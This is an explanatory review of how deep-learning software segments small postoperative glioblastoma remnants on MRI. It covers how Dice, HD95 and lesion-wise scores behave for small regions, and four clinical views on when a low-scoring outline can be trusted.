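# When to trust small tumour regions in automated segmentation

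## Tumour regions, segmentation software and the Dice score

Tumour segmentation is the labelling of every voxel of a medical scan as belonging to a given tissue or not. A voxel is a pixel with depth, in brain imaging usually a cube one millimetre on a side. Doctors can do this labelling by hand or with semi-automatic tools, but it is slow. Slachta, Halaj and colleagues (2026) report in *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* that outlining one glioblastoma used to take around 45 minutes at their hospital and takes about 3 with current software. This software is now a neural network, which outlines whole brain tumours well but does worse on their small parts. One of those parts is the enhancing tumour, the tissue that brightens on MRI after an injection of contrast agent, and in glioblastoma it matters most in treatment decisions. Clinicians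 therefore need to know when they can rely on the software's outline of a small region. Most of the evidence concerns glioblastoma, the most aggressive of the common brain cancers, with a median survival of around 15 months.

In a typical case, a surgeon has removed a glioblastoma, believes that no enhancing tumour is left, and orders the routine scan for the next day. The scan shows a fluid-filled cavity where the tumour was, with a bright line a millimetre or two thick along part of its wall. The line could be tumour, or it could be healthy tissue that brightened because of the surgery. The clinician has to decide whether it is tumour, how much of it there is, and whether that amount justifies a second operation, a larger radiation target, or just a note for comparison with the next scan.

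Lines like this are common. In *Timing of Early Postoperative MRI following Primary Glioblastoma Surgery*, Rykkje, Larsen and colleagues (2023) reviewed the early scans of 311 patients in Copenhagen, 47 of whom had measurable tumour. Among the rest, they found linear enhancement thinner than 3 mm in 93 of the 183 scans from the first 48 hours and in 56 of the 81 later ones. They classed 174 patients as having residual tumour too small to measure, but in 46 of those the neuroradiologists were unsure whether it was tumour.

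Thin, smooth lines of enhancement are usually a reaction to surgery, while thick or nodular enhancement favours tumour, according to Isaac (2026), in *Post-therapy imaging of adult brain tumours*. This rule is more reliable for nodules than for lines. In a series by Bette and colleagues, which the 2021 systematic review *Surgically Induced Contrast Enhancements on Intraoperative and Early Postoperative MRI* summarises, 68 of 73 nodular enhancements were residual tumour and 39 of 59 linear ones were reactive. A linear enhancement therefore has up to a one-in-three chance of being tumour, which is low for reopening the skull but high to ignore.

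The surgeon's impression during the operation does not settle whether a small bright spot on the scan is tumour. *Can we make it up?* (Jeising, Reinken and colleagues, 2026) describes 46 patients in Düsseldorf who had a second operation within six weeks because the scan showed unexpected residual tumour. In all of them, the first removal had looked complete during surgery. The series can't show how often surgeons are wrong, because it included only patients who had a remnant. Sometimes the bright spot is blood. The 2025 review *RANO 2.0* includes scans of a 72-year-old man with a bright lesion right beside the cavity, which was a small clot between two folds of the brain and had vanished by a later scan.

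### Four sequences and the regions drawn from them

An MRI scanner produces different kinds of image, called sequences, depending on the timing of its pulses. Four are standard for brain tumours, and the *Canadian Expert Consensus Recommendations for the Diagnosis and Management of Glioblastoma* report unanimous agreement on them as the minimum for a suspected case.

- **T1** shows the anatomy, with fluid dark.
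- **T1 after contrast** is the same picture after an injection of gadolinium, which leaks out of damaged or newly grown vessels and brightens the tissue around them. Aggressive tumours grow such vessels.
- **T2** shows water as bright, so swelling lights up, but so does ordinary fluid.
- **FLAIR** is a T2 image that suppresses the signal from free fluid, which makes the swelling around a tumour easier to separate from the fluid next to it.

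The plain T1 is important after surgery because some blood products are bright on T1 even without contrast. A spot that is bright on both the plain and contrast T1 images may be blood, and only a spot that gets brighter after contrast is enhancing. Subtracting the plain image from the contrast image makes this easier to see.

Annotators use these sequences to draw a small set of regions. The usual definitions come from BraTS, the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge, which has run since 2012 and supplies most of the public training data. *The 2024 Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* (Correia de Verdier, Saluja and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition on treated patients, which has four basic labels: enhancing tissue, non-enhancing core (dead tissue and cysts), the surrounding FLAIR brightness (swelling, infiltrating tumour and radiation effects together), and the resection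 cavity. Two more regions combine these labels, and neither includes the cavity. *Tumour core* is the enhancing tissue plus the non-enhancing core, roughly what a surgeon takes out. *Whole tumour* is the tumour core plus the FLAIR region.

The BraTS protocol also has a rule for the bright line in the case above. Annotators label thick or nodular enhancement as enhancing tissue and leave out the thin linear enhancement typical of treatment. Helland, Bouget and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation*, define residual tumour in their 423 early postoperative scans from Norway and Sweden as whatever is bright after contrast and darker on plain T1, with no stated exclusion for thin lines. The same rim could therefore be labelled background in one dataset and tumour in the other. Helland and colleagues trained their network on the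 BraTS scans first and then on their own, so its training labels followed both conventions.

Enhancing tumour takes up less volume than the FLAIR abnormality even before surgery. In a cohort of 470 patients, Johnstad, Reinertsen and colleagues (2026), in *Population-based validation of the RANO categories for extent of resection in glioblastoma*, measured medians of 30 mL and 63 mL respectively. Surgery widened the gap, because surgeons at these hospitals targeted the enhancing tumour and left most of the FLAIR region in place. The median enhancing volume after resection was 0.4 mL. The BraTS post-treatment scans also include later follow-ups, in which tumour has often regrown. Even so, Torrejón, Hernández and Sánchez (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Models for Multi-task 3D Brain Tumor*, found that enhancing tumour was present in 75.4% of the annotated cases but made up only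 12.2% of the segmented volume. About 99% of all voxels were background. Each scan has about 7.2 million voxels, so a remnant of 0.4 mL, or 400 voxels, is about one voxel in 18,000.

### From scan to outline

Nearly all current segmentation software is based on the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed for microscope images. Versions for three-dimensional scans work in five steps.

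1. *Preparation.* The software aligns the sequences, removes the skull, resamples everything to one-millimetre voxels and cuts the volume into blocks, commonly 128 voxels on a side. Each voxel now has up to four brightness values, one per sequence.
2. *The way down.* Small filters slide across the block, each computing a weighted sum over a voxel and its immediate neighbours. The network then halves the resolution and filters again. In nnU-Net, a widely used self-configuring version, five halvings shrink the block from 128 cells on a side to 4, so each remaining cell stands for a piece of brain about 3 cm wide. This is how surroundings enter the calculation, for example that a bright line lies next to a cavity.
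3. *The way up.* The network doubles the resolution step by step back to 128. At each level it joins on a copy of the detailed features from the way down, since a cell 3 cm wide can't say where a one-millimetre rim runs.
4. *Probabilities.* The last layer gives every voxel a number between 0 and 1 for each tissue or region. Neighbouring blocks overlap, and the software averages the results. It often averages several networks too: Isensee, Jäger and colleagues (2020), in *nnU-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, won that year's BraTS with 25 of them.
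5. *The cut-off.* Each voxel gets the tissue with the highest probability, or else every voxel above some cut-off joins the region.

The outline on the screen does not show the probabilities, so a voxel at 0.51 looks the same as one at 0.99. The cut-off need not be 0.5. *Optimized U-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2021) tried values from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05 and kept what worked best.

Developers often clean up the segmentation afterwards, which can remove small regions. The 2021 developers found each separate speck of enhancing tumour and relabelled it as dead tissue if it had fewer than 16 voxels and an average probability below 0.9. If the whole scan then had fewer than 73 enhancing voxels (0.073 mL), again with an average probability below 0.9, they relabelled all of them. Isensee and colleagues had done something similar the year before and explained that it improved their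 ranking. When the reference had no enhancing tumour, BraTS gave a perfect score for predicting none and zero for predicting even one voxel, so deleting small predictions raised the ranking even though some of the deleted tumour was real. This makes sense in a competition, but in a clinic a faint sliver of real remaining tumour could disappear before anyone looked at it.

The network learns from reference segmentations, the outlines that experts have drawn on scans. It starts with arbitrary filter weights and processes a block from one of these scans. A formula called the loss measures how far its probabilities lie from the reference, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. nnU-Net repeats this 250,000 times. The usual loss combines cross-entropy with a version of the Dice score described below. Cross-entropy penalises low probabilities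 for the correct label at each voxel, but when 99% of voxels are background, a network that found no tumour anywhere would still do quite well on it. The Dice part measures overlap region by region, so it penalises a missed region however small it is. However, Isensee and colleagues point out that in a scan with few tumour voxels a small error produces a large correction to the weights, which helps if the network was wrong but does harm if the reference was wrong.

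The reference outlines are partly automated. For BraTS 2024, five networks of the nnU-Net family drafted outlines for about 2,200 cases from seven hospitals, and an algorithm merged the five drafts. Annotators then corrected the result, and a neuroradiologist approved it or sent it back. Correia de Verdier and colleagues list the errors that annotators typically had to fix, including blood vessels labelled as enhancing tissue, lesions bright on plain T1 that were given the same label, and faint enhancement that the drafts had partly missed.

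### Scoring an outline

The standard score is the Dice score. For a software outline $A$ and a reference $B$, with $|A|$ meaning the number of voxels in $A$,

$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The Dice score of two outlines is twice their shared volume divided by the sum of their volumes, so identical outlines score 1 and outlines that don't overlap score 0.

Suppose the reference for a remnant has 200 voxels, or 0.2 mL. If the software outlines 160 voxels, 120 of them inside the reference, Dice is 2 × 120 / (160 + 200) = 0.67. If it outlines 250 voxels, 150 of them inside the reference, Dice is 2 × 150 / (250 + 200) = 0.67. The two outlines get the same score, although the first is too small and the second too big. The difference might matter a good deal to a clinician, because Helland and colleagues count anything under 0.175 mL as complete removal. The first outline, at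 0.16 mL, falls below that threshold, and the second, at 0.25 mL, falls above it.

Dice also tends to fall as a region shrinks, even when the software misplaces the edge by the same distance. When both outlines are empty, Dice is undefined (zero divided by zero). If the reference outline is empty, BraTS assigns 1 when the software also predicts nothing and 0 when it predicts anything. Helland and colleagues instead leave out patients with no residual tumour, who were 149 of their 423. The two sources' average scores for enhancing tumour therefore measure different things, and the Helland average doesn't reflect false alarms in patients with no residual tumour.

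The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, or HD95, measures how far apart the two outlines lie, in millimetres. The plain Hausdorff distance takes each point of one outline, finds the nearest point of the other, does the same in the opposite direction, and reports the largest distance:

$$\text{HD}(A,B)=\max\left\{\max_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B} d(a,b),\ \max_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A} d(a,b)\right\}$$

A single stray voxel on the far side of the head would determine the maximum distance between two outlines, so HD95 uses the 95th percentile of the distances instead. This protects less well in small regions, because a stray speck of a dozen voxels makes up more than 5% of a 160-voxel outline.

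HD95 values depend heavily on the scoring method. Torrejón and colleagues got 6 to 8 mm for enhancing tumour from five networks, against 36 mm for a leading BraTS 2024 entry with a slightly better Dice score. At least part of that gap arises because they scored all the enhancing tumour in a scan together, while the challenge scores each lesion separately and penalises every one that the software misses or falsely detects.

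Volume difference, the simplest of the three, is the software volume minus the reference volume, or the absolute value of that difference. In the example above it is −0.04 mL for the first outline and +0.05 mL for the second, so it distinguishes the two outlines, which Dice could not. However, it ignores position, so an outline of 200 voxels on the wrong side of the cavity would have a volume difference of zero and a Dice score of zero.

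Current Dice scores are lower for enhancing tumour than for whole tumour, and the gap is wider on post-treatment scans. On scans from before surgery, *SegGuidedNet* (Maqsood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reaches 0.93 for whole tumour and 0.86 to 0.87 for enhancing tumour. On the post-treatment scans of Torrejón and colleagues, the score is 0.87 to 0.89 for whole tumour but only 0.74 to 0.78 for enhancing tumour. On the early postoperative scans of Helland and colleagues, the score for enhancing tumour is about 0.6.

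### What the volumes are for

Doctors use the enhancing region in three ways. After surgery, the enhancing volume left on the early scan is the main measure of how complete the operation was. During treatment, changes in that volume between scans help doctors judge whether the tumour is progressing or responding. Before radiotherapy, the cavity and any remaining enhancement help define the radiation target.

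A ball of 1 mL has a radius of about 6.2 mm, and one of 0.175 mL has a radius of about 3.5 mm, roughly the size of a pea. But remnants along a cavity wall are seldom balls. Spread into a sheet 1 mm thick, 0.175 mL covers a patch about 13 mm square, which is easy to miss on the scans with 5 mm slices that made up most of Helland and colleagues' Swedish data. A spherical tumour of 30 mL leaves a cavity nearly 4 cm across. A bright line 1 mm thick around that whole cavity would have a volume of about 5 mL, so labelling it tumour rather than reaction can raise the measured remnant from nothing to 5 mL.

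## Four views on when a low-scoring region can be trusted

Suppose the surgeon runs segmentation software on the next-day scan. It outlines 0.4 mL of enhancing tumour along the cavity wall, and its average Dice score for this region is 0.6. Some specialists would advise against using the outline because the software agrees too poorly with experts for clinical use (the score-based view). Others would ask what the surgeon needs the outline for, since a rough one can be good enough for some purposes (the task-based view). Researchers who study uncertainty would want to know how uncertain the software's prediction is for this particular patient (the uncertainty-based view). The bodies that advise and regulate hospitals mostly allow such tools, provided that a trained clinician checks and corrects the outline first (the review-based view). Most people in the field hold some mixture of these views.

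### The score-based view

If the software's outline of the enhancing tumour overlaps little with the expert's, the simplest explanation is that the software puts the boundary in the wrong place or misses tissue altogether. On the score-based view, a hospital should reject such an outline, just as it would reject a blood test that disagreed this often with its reference laboratory.

People who hold this view worry most that a good average can conceal a bad region. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model does worse. These subsets tend to be rare, poorly labelled or hard to tell apart from something else. Thin postoperative remnants fit that description because they take up few voxels, annotators follow conflicting rules for them, and they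 look like a reaction to surgery. The paper recommends measuring and reporting performance on such subsets whenever a hospital deploys a model. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for this kind of check, is meant to help answer the question "Does this model work for every patient?" and covers differences between scanners and imaging protocols as well as between patients.

The BraTS organisers changed their own scoring in 2023 for a related reason. They had ranked entries by one Dice score per region for the whole scan, but patients with metastases or with meningioma (a tumour of the brain's lining) can have several separate lesions, and a large one swamps the rest. *Analysis of the BraTS 2023 Intracranial Meningioma Segmentation Challenge* (2024) describes the replacement, a lesion-wise score:

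$$\text{Lesion-wise Dice}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\text{Dice}(l_i)}{L+FP}$$

Here $L$ is the number of lesions in the reference, $\text{Dice}(l_i)$ is the score for lesion $i$, and $FP$ is the number of false lesions (predicted lesions that touch no reference lesion). Each missed or false lesion adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. Suppose a patient has one lesion of 10 mL and another of 0.1 mL, and the software outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one. A single Dice score for the scan would be 2 × 10 / (10 + 10.1) = 0.995, while the lesion-wise score is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* (2026) also calls for a standard lesion-wise framework, on the grounds that conventional scores leave out information that clinicians need.

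The BraTS score is designed to protect small lesions, but it treats even the reference as unreliable below a certain size. It ignores reference lesions smaller than 50 voxels, or 0.05 mL, because some of them may be annotation mistakes that the dataset's reviewers missed.

### The task-based view

Liu, Mhlanga and colleagues (2023) argue in *Need for objective task-based evaluation of AI-based segmentation methods for quantitative PET* that developers should judge software on the clinical task for which the scan was acquired, because the Dice score does not measure performance on that task. They tested how well networks measured the volume of lung tumours on PET, a scan that shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, and found that networks with similar Dice scores could differ in how well they measured volume.

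In residual glioblastoma, the task is often classification. RANO, the international group that sets response criteria for brain tumours, classes a resection as maximal if it leaves 1 mL or less of enhancing tumour, and as submaximal if it leaves more. In *Standardized evaluation of the extent of resection in glioblastoma*, Luque, Skogen and colleagues (2024) therefore judged their software by whether it assigned the right class and whether the classes separated patients who lived longer from those who didn't.

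A test like this can rank two segmentations in the opposite order from the Dice score. If the true remnant is 0.4 mL and the software finds only half of it, Dice is 2 × 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.67, but the patient is still classified correctly. If the true remnant is 1.1 mL and the software correctly outlines 0.9 mL of it, Dice is 2 × 0.9 / (0.9 + 1.1) = 0.90, but the patient is misclassified.

Luque and colleagues also reject the idea that a higher Dice score is always better. Experts who outline the same early postoperative scan agree poorly, so if software matches one expert much better than another expert could, it has probably learned that expert's habits.

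*Metrics reloaded* (2022) sets out a procedure for choosing a measure, in which researchers first fill in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties such as the target's size and shape and whether its exact boundary matters. Radiotherapy planning needs an exact boundary, so it calls for a different measure from a task that needs only a rough location. *A methodology for clinically driven interactive segmentation evaluation* (2025) warns that Dice alone can misrepresent small and fine structures, and recommends testing whether software reaches a clinically meaningful endpoint.

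Liu and colleagues, who favour task-based evaluation, agree with a nuclear medicine task force's RELAINCE guideline that the Dice score is useful for judging a method's early promise. They also acknowledge that the "true" volume in their own test came from a physician's outline. Measuring volume instead of overlap doesn't help if that outline is wrong. Survival avoids this problem, but it depends on many things besides the remnant, so it is an imprecise test of an outline.

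Luque and colleagues found that their software underestimated volumes at another hospital, and they warn against using it with any threshold other than 1 mL until someone has validated it at that threshold. So a tool can be good enough for RANO's 1 mL threshold but not for the 0.175 mL threshold that Helland and colleagues use.

### The uncertainty-based view

A hospital would see an average Dice of 0.6 if every outline were mediocre, but also if six outlines in ten were perfect and the other four missed the tumour completely. A surgeon looking at one outline can't tell from the average which is the case. An average rate of correct classes has the same limitation.

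Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, frame the problem as a patient asking "Are you sure?" Developers test software on patients for whom the correct answer is known, but in the clinic it is not yet known, so the clinician needs a signal that varies from case to case. Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence*, extend the point to high-stakes decisions in general, where a model can be accurate on average while its predictions for particular people are very uncertain.

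Banerji and colleagues would also like the software to indicate the source of its uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge, for instance when a network processes a kind of scan that its training data lacked, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the measurement, as when a 1 mm rim runs through a 5 mm slice, and extra training cannot remove it.

Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* that clinical use of segmentation will stay limited until software can report its confidence in each voxel for individual patients. Their example is a tumour that looks slightly larger than on the last scan. A clinician who has only a single volume from each scan can't separate growth from measurement noise, but a range around each volume gives some basis for doing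 so. These researchers have a stake in the answer, since UCSF's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis* discloses a pending patent application on their method.

Mehta, Filos and colleagues (2021), in *QU-BraTS*, wanted software to be confident where it is right and uncertain where it is wrong, so that experts could go straight to the doubtful voxels instead of reviewing the whole outline. Their scoring penalised software that marked too many correct voxels as uncertain, because this gives experts unnecessary work.

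The doubt signal can itself be wrong, as supporters of this view acknowledge. Banerji and colleagues point out that a poorly trained model may give confident, incorrect advice. In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) add that a signal can look excellent across a whole scan and still fail on the enhancing tumour, so developers must test it region by region.

Banerji and colleagues propose *conformal prediction* as a remedy. It compares the model's confidence on past cases with the true answers, and uses the comparison to replace a single answer with a set of answers. The set contains the truth with a probability the clinician chooses, say 95%, provided the new patient resembles the past ones. However, the standard guarantee holds on average across patients, so a method could reach 95% overall and do much worse on thin remnants unless its developers calibrated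 it on those separately. The same concern about averages appears in the score-based view.

### The review-based view

Official guidance mostly takes this view. The fullest statement is the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), written for British clinicians who use software to outline organs and tumours before radiation. The College distinguishes software that is generally poor at outlining a region from software that occasionally fails on a single patient. A general weakness affects most cases, so it shows up in testing before the hospital starts using the software, but even a carefully chosen test set may not include a rare failure. The College concludes that only a clinician looking at each outline can catch rare failures.

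If a clinician has to check every outline, a mediocre average score matters less, because the outline is a draft. The College asks reviewers to check each structure slice by slice in three planes, starting with the tumour target and nearby organs, and to spend more time where the software is known to do badly. Whoever approves the outline is responsible for its use.

NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on treatments and technologies, reached a similar position in 2023. Its guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning*, allows nine products to be used if a trained professional reviews every outline and edits it where necessary. The committee judged that the risk was likely to be low with this review. Its clinical experts added that staff learn over time where a given product goes wrong, and so correct its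 errors faster.

American regulators have cleared at least one glioblastoma tool, MRIMath i2Contour, on similar terms. According to the clearance record reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, it is an aid for trained medical professionals, who can review, redraw and approve outlines in its interface, and it should not be used as the sole diagnostic measure.

NICE's judgement of low risk supports the surgeon's case less than it appears to. It relied partly on the absence of reported adverse events, and NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring* requires developers to collect more data while hospitals use the products. The products also mainly outline healthy organs, and the contours that needed major edits or were unusable were typically those of small structures such as the optic chiasm and the pituitary gland. A reviewer knows that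 the patient has a pituitary gland and roughly where it is, but has to decide whether a bright line on a cavity wall is tumour.

The College accepts many points from the other views. Reviewers are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite their own contrary evidence, and to *anchoring*, in which the first outline they see pulls their judgement towards it. Automated outlines tend to have smooth, plausible shapes, which makes some errors hard to notice. The College's suggested remedies include showing reviewers how uncertain the software is. It also wants tests of the resulting radiation dose, because overlap scores alone don't show whether an error matters clinically. NICE adds that clinicians who stop drawing outlines themselves may lose the skill they need to check them.

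### Which combinations hold together

Some of these views are easy to combine. Wong and colleagues use regional scores together with regional tests of uncertainty. Luque and colleagues judge their software by the clinical class but still insist that clinicians review its output. The uncertainty and task views combine especially well because a range can be compared with a threshold. If the software reports 0.4 mL with a well-calibrated range of 0.2 to 0.7 mL, the whole range lies below RANO's 1 mL threshold, so the surgeon can rely on the class while doubting the exact outline. If it reports 0.8 mL with a range of 0.5 to 1.3 mL, the class is uncertain and someone needs to check the result.

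A combination can also rest on an assumption that its designers haven't tested. *Analysis of the 2024 BraTS Meningioma Radiotherapy Planning Automated Segmentation Challenge* (2024) describes a scoring rule with no penalty for false lesions, because the treating team can easily delete them from the plan. The 2023 challenge gave a false lesion a score of zero. The rules differ because they serve different purposes, but the radiotherapy rule is safe only if clinicians do delete the false lesions, and automation bias may sometimes lead them not to. The rule would also be a poor fit for the surgeon's scan, where a false remnant could push a patient over the 1 mL line or prompt a second operation.

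Other combinations of these views don't work. Mehta and colleagues hope to save time by sending experts to the flagged voxels, while the College wants every slice checked. A hospital can add flags to a full review, but it then loses most of the time saving. If it reviews only the flagged voxels, nobody sees the errors the software missed.

The score-based and task-based views can be combined by using Dice as an early screen and a clinical test before use. If a region fails the screen but passes the clinical test, a strict score-based reader would reject the tool and a task-based reader would accept it. The score-based and review-based views conflict over whether a clinician should see a poor draft segmentation at all, since it might save time or might bias the reviewer towards a mistake.

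### The questions that divide them

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions, which evidence can at least partly answer.

1. Does a low score reflect the arithmetic of small regions, real error by the software, or disagreement among experts? The score-based view needs a good part of it to be real error.
2. Does the error change a decision? An outline can be wrong in ways that leave the resection class, the judgement of growth or the radiation dose as they were, and the task-based view depends on knowing how often that happens.
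3. Can the software flag its own error? If it is confidently wrong about small remnants, the uncertainty-based view loses its main advantage where the surgeon most needs it.
4. Do clinicians catch the error? The review-based view assumes that they usually do, on a kind of tissue about which they often disagree.
5. What proof is enough? A regional score, a correct class, a calibrated range and a supervised trial in the hospital's own patients are different standards, and a tool can meet one and fail another. NICE was willing to let hospitals start while developers gathered the missing evidence, whereas a strict score-based reader would want it first.

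## How region size drives the overlap score

The score-based view assumes that a low Dice score reflects real error by the software. But for a small region, part of any low score comes from the Dice formula, and a calculation with spheres shows how large that part can be.

### One error at three sizes

Suppose a tumour is a perfect ball of radius $r$, and the software draws a ball with the same centre that is $d$ millimetres too small all round. The drawn ball lies entirely inside the true one, so the shared volume is just the volume of the drawn ball. The factor 4π/3 appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

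$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2(r-d)^3}{(r-d)^3+r^3}$$

The table gives the results for an outline 1 mm too small. The last column is for an outline 1 mm too large.

| True radius | True volume | Volume drawn | Hausdorff distance | Dice | Dice if 1 mm too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 33.5 mL | 28.7 mL | 1 mm | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 6.2 mm | 1.0 mL | 0.59 mL | 1 mm | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 3.5 mm | 0.18 mL | 0.07 mL | 1 mm | 0.53 | 0.64 |

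In every row, each point on the drawn surface lies exactly 1 mm from the true surface, which is one voxel at the usual resolution. Dice falls as the ball gets smaller because the outermost millimetre holds more of its volume: 14% for the largest ball, 41% for the middle one and 64% for the smallest. The formula depends only on the ratio $d/r$. For small errors, Dice is close to $1-1.5\,d/r$, so halving the radius roughly doubles the gap between Dice and 1.

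The last column also shows that drawing the outline too large lowers the overlap score less than drawing it too small by the same distance, and the difference is greater for smaller tumours. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) warn about this asymmetry in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*. It matters in radiotherapy, for example, where the two kinds of error have different consequences.

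The same boundary error lowers Dice more for other shapes of the same volume, because a ball has the least surface for its volume. The 1 mm rim around a whole cavity from the first section has a volume of about 5 mL, five times that of the ball that scored 0.74. If the software makes the same 1 mm error and draws that rim one voxel too far out, the two outlines share no voxels and Dice is zero.

### How much of a real score this explains

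Bouget, Faanes and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic and Standardized Surgical Reporting for Central Nervous System Tumors*, trained networks on scans from before and after brain surgery and broke the scores down by tumour volume. Their 7,171 preoperative scans covered gliomas, meningiomas and metastases, and the average Dice for the tumour core was 0.87. It was above 0.90 for tumours larger than 6 mL, above 0.80 for those between 1.5 and 6 mL, and 0.72 for smaller ones. These are roughly the scores that balls of the same volumes would get if the error were 1 mm or slightly less at every size.

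Averages like these also include tumours that the software never found. For 94 tumours, its outline didn't overlap the reference at all. Small size alone doesn't explain these zero scores, because an outline 1 mm too small all round would still overlap any ball more than 2 mm wide. Tumours smaller than 1 mL were a small minority of the dataset but made up 49 of the 94 misses.

After surgery the scores were lower at every size. Enhancing remnants larger than 2 mL averaged 0.80, those between 1 and 2 mL 0.61, and those under 1 mL 0.48. Volume can't be the whole explanation, because a ball of 1 to 2 mL outlined 1 mm too small would score between 0.74 and 0.80, and preoperative tumours under 1.5 mL also scored higher than the 1 to 2 mL remnants. Remnants are often thin and broken into pieces, which gives them more surface than a ball, and they sit next to blood that can look like tumour. Experts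 also disagree about them more. But the software also missed the remnant entirely in 61 of the 1,375 patients who had a remnant and all four sequences.

So size accounts for most of the difference between large and small tumours before surgery, but only for part of the low scores afterwards.

### Scans with no enhancing tumour

Small errors lower the overlap score most when the reference is empty. A single false voxel then scores 0, the same as a false 50 mL tumour. A blank prediction scores 1 in BraTS, while some other studies exclude it from the average.

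A few such scans can change an average a lot. Suppose a test set has 90 patients with enhancing tumour, for whom the software's mean score is 0.80, and 10 patients without any. If the software correctly draws nothing in those 10, the mean over all 100 is 0.82. If it draws one false voxel in each of them, the mean is 0.72. Those ten voxels, 0.01 mL in total, lower the mean by 0.10, which is more than the usual gap between good entries in a competition.

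*Adaptable Segmentation Pipeline for Diverse Brain Tumors* (Capellán-Martín, Parida and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to four BraTS 2025 tasks, including one on children's tumours. After combining their networks, the team deleted small isolated pieces from the predictions and relabelled some of the rest. On the 91 validation scans of children, this clean-up raised the overlap score for oedema (swelling around the tumour) from 0.868 to 0.967 and lowered the enhancing-tumour score from 0.677 to 0.650. The oedema scores equal 79/91 and 88/91, and the score for how well the surfaces matched was identical to the overlap score both before and after, which suggests that every scan scored either 0 or 1. The clean-up apparently moved nine children from 0 to 1, almost certainly because it removed specks of oedema where the reference had none. The score of 0.967 therefore shows that the software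 usually predicts no oedema when there is none, but it shows very little about how well the software outlines oedema.

Leaving out patients with no tumour avoids this problem but hides false alarms. Bouget and colleagues reported Dice only for patients who had the tissue in question, and for enhancing remnants they counted anyone with less than 0.175 mL as having none. The average was 0.70, which doesn't reflect the errors in about 29% of patients without a remnant, where the software found one anyway.

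Whether the average Dice includes patients without a remnant can also change how hospitals compare. In scans from Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg, the average was 0.47 for patients with a remnant, and the software correctly marked nothing in about 85% of patients without one. If the patients without a remnant count, with a 1 for each correct blank and a 0 for each false alarm, the Gothenburg average rises to about 0.62, while the BraTS average falls only from 0.80 to 0.79. The gap between the two sets of scans therefore shrinks from 0.33 to about 0.17, with the same software and the same outlines.

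In the example with 100 patients, the ten false voxels would shift the median by only ten places in the ranking, usually a small change. But the median can also hide serious failures. Software that scores 0.85 on each of 60 patients and misses the tumour completely in the other 40 has a median of 0.85 and a mean of 0.51.

The mean overlap score over all patients, the mean over patients with tumour and the median measure different things. Readers can compare them only if they know how many patients had empty references and how the software handled those cases.

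### Four repairs and their weaknesses

*Metrics reloaded* recommends an overlap score such as Dice by default, but makes an exception when the structures are consistently small compared with the voxels and the reference may be unreliable. Postoperative remnants meet both conditions. For these, it advises researchers to add a boundary measure and to consider treating the task as object detection rather than voxel labelling. It also advises measuring volume if volume matters. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, a later commentary on the framework, adds that no single measure is enough and that clinicians often prefer a simple one, such as liver volume.

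**Surface Dice with a tolerance** is the boundary measure that *Metrics reloaded* suggests when annotators' outlines are imprecise. It is the share of the two surfaces' combined area that lies within a chosen distance of the other surface. With a tolerance of 1 mm, all three balls in the table score a perfect 1, which removes the size effect. With a tolerance of 0.5 mm they all score 0, so the result depends heavily on the tolerance. A perfect score can also hide an important error. The smallest ball has a true volume of 0.18 mL, just above the 0.175 mL below which Helland and colleagues count the removal as complete. Its outline has a volume of only 0.07 mL, so the removal would wrongly count as complete. Reinke and colleagues also note that programs differ in how they extract a boundary from voxels, so two programs can give different surface scores for the same outline.

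**Lesion-wise scores** prevent a large tumour from masking a missed small one, but they give a speck the same weight as a tumour. If the software outlines a single 30 mL tumour perfectly and adds one false speck elsewhere, the score falls from 1 to 0.5. This gives developers another reason to delete small predictions, even though some are real. The scores also depend on how the scoring program pairs predicted lesions with real ones. Bouget and colleagues point out that one program might accept any overlap above 0.1% as a match while another requires 50%, which changes both the number of detected lesions and their average Dice.

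**Size-stratified reporting** gives a separate score for each range of volumes, as in the figures above. It is probably the most informative of the repairs, since a surgeon assessing a 0.4 mL remnant can look up the score for remnants under 1 mL. But a false lesion has no true volume, so it fits no size range and is left out of the results. Narrow ranges also contain few patients, which makes their averages uncertain, so *Metrics reloaded* recommends confidence intervals on every score.

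**Minimum-size filters**, such as the 50-voxel limit in BraTS, exclude small regions from scoring, which has a large effect on the results. When Bouget and colleagues scored remnants as separate objects and discarded those under 75 voxels (0.075 mL), the average HD95 fell from 8.7 to 4.3 mm with the same software and patients. Some of that fall came from pairing each predicted piece with a real one. The filter makes sense for comparing programs, since an annotator's slip shouldn't decide a competition. But software could miss every remnant below the cut-off without lowering its score, so the score can't show whether the software is reliable on regions that small.

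*Multi-Reference Evaluation of Deep Learning Tumour Segmentation in Multi-Sequence Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma MRI* summarises earlier work in which small, reasonable changes to the measure, the averaging or the handling of test cases altered competition rankings.

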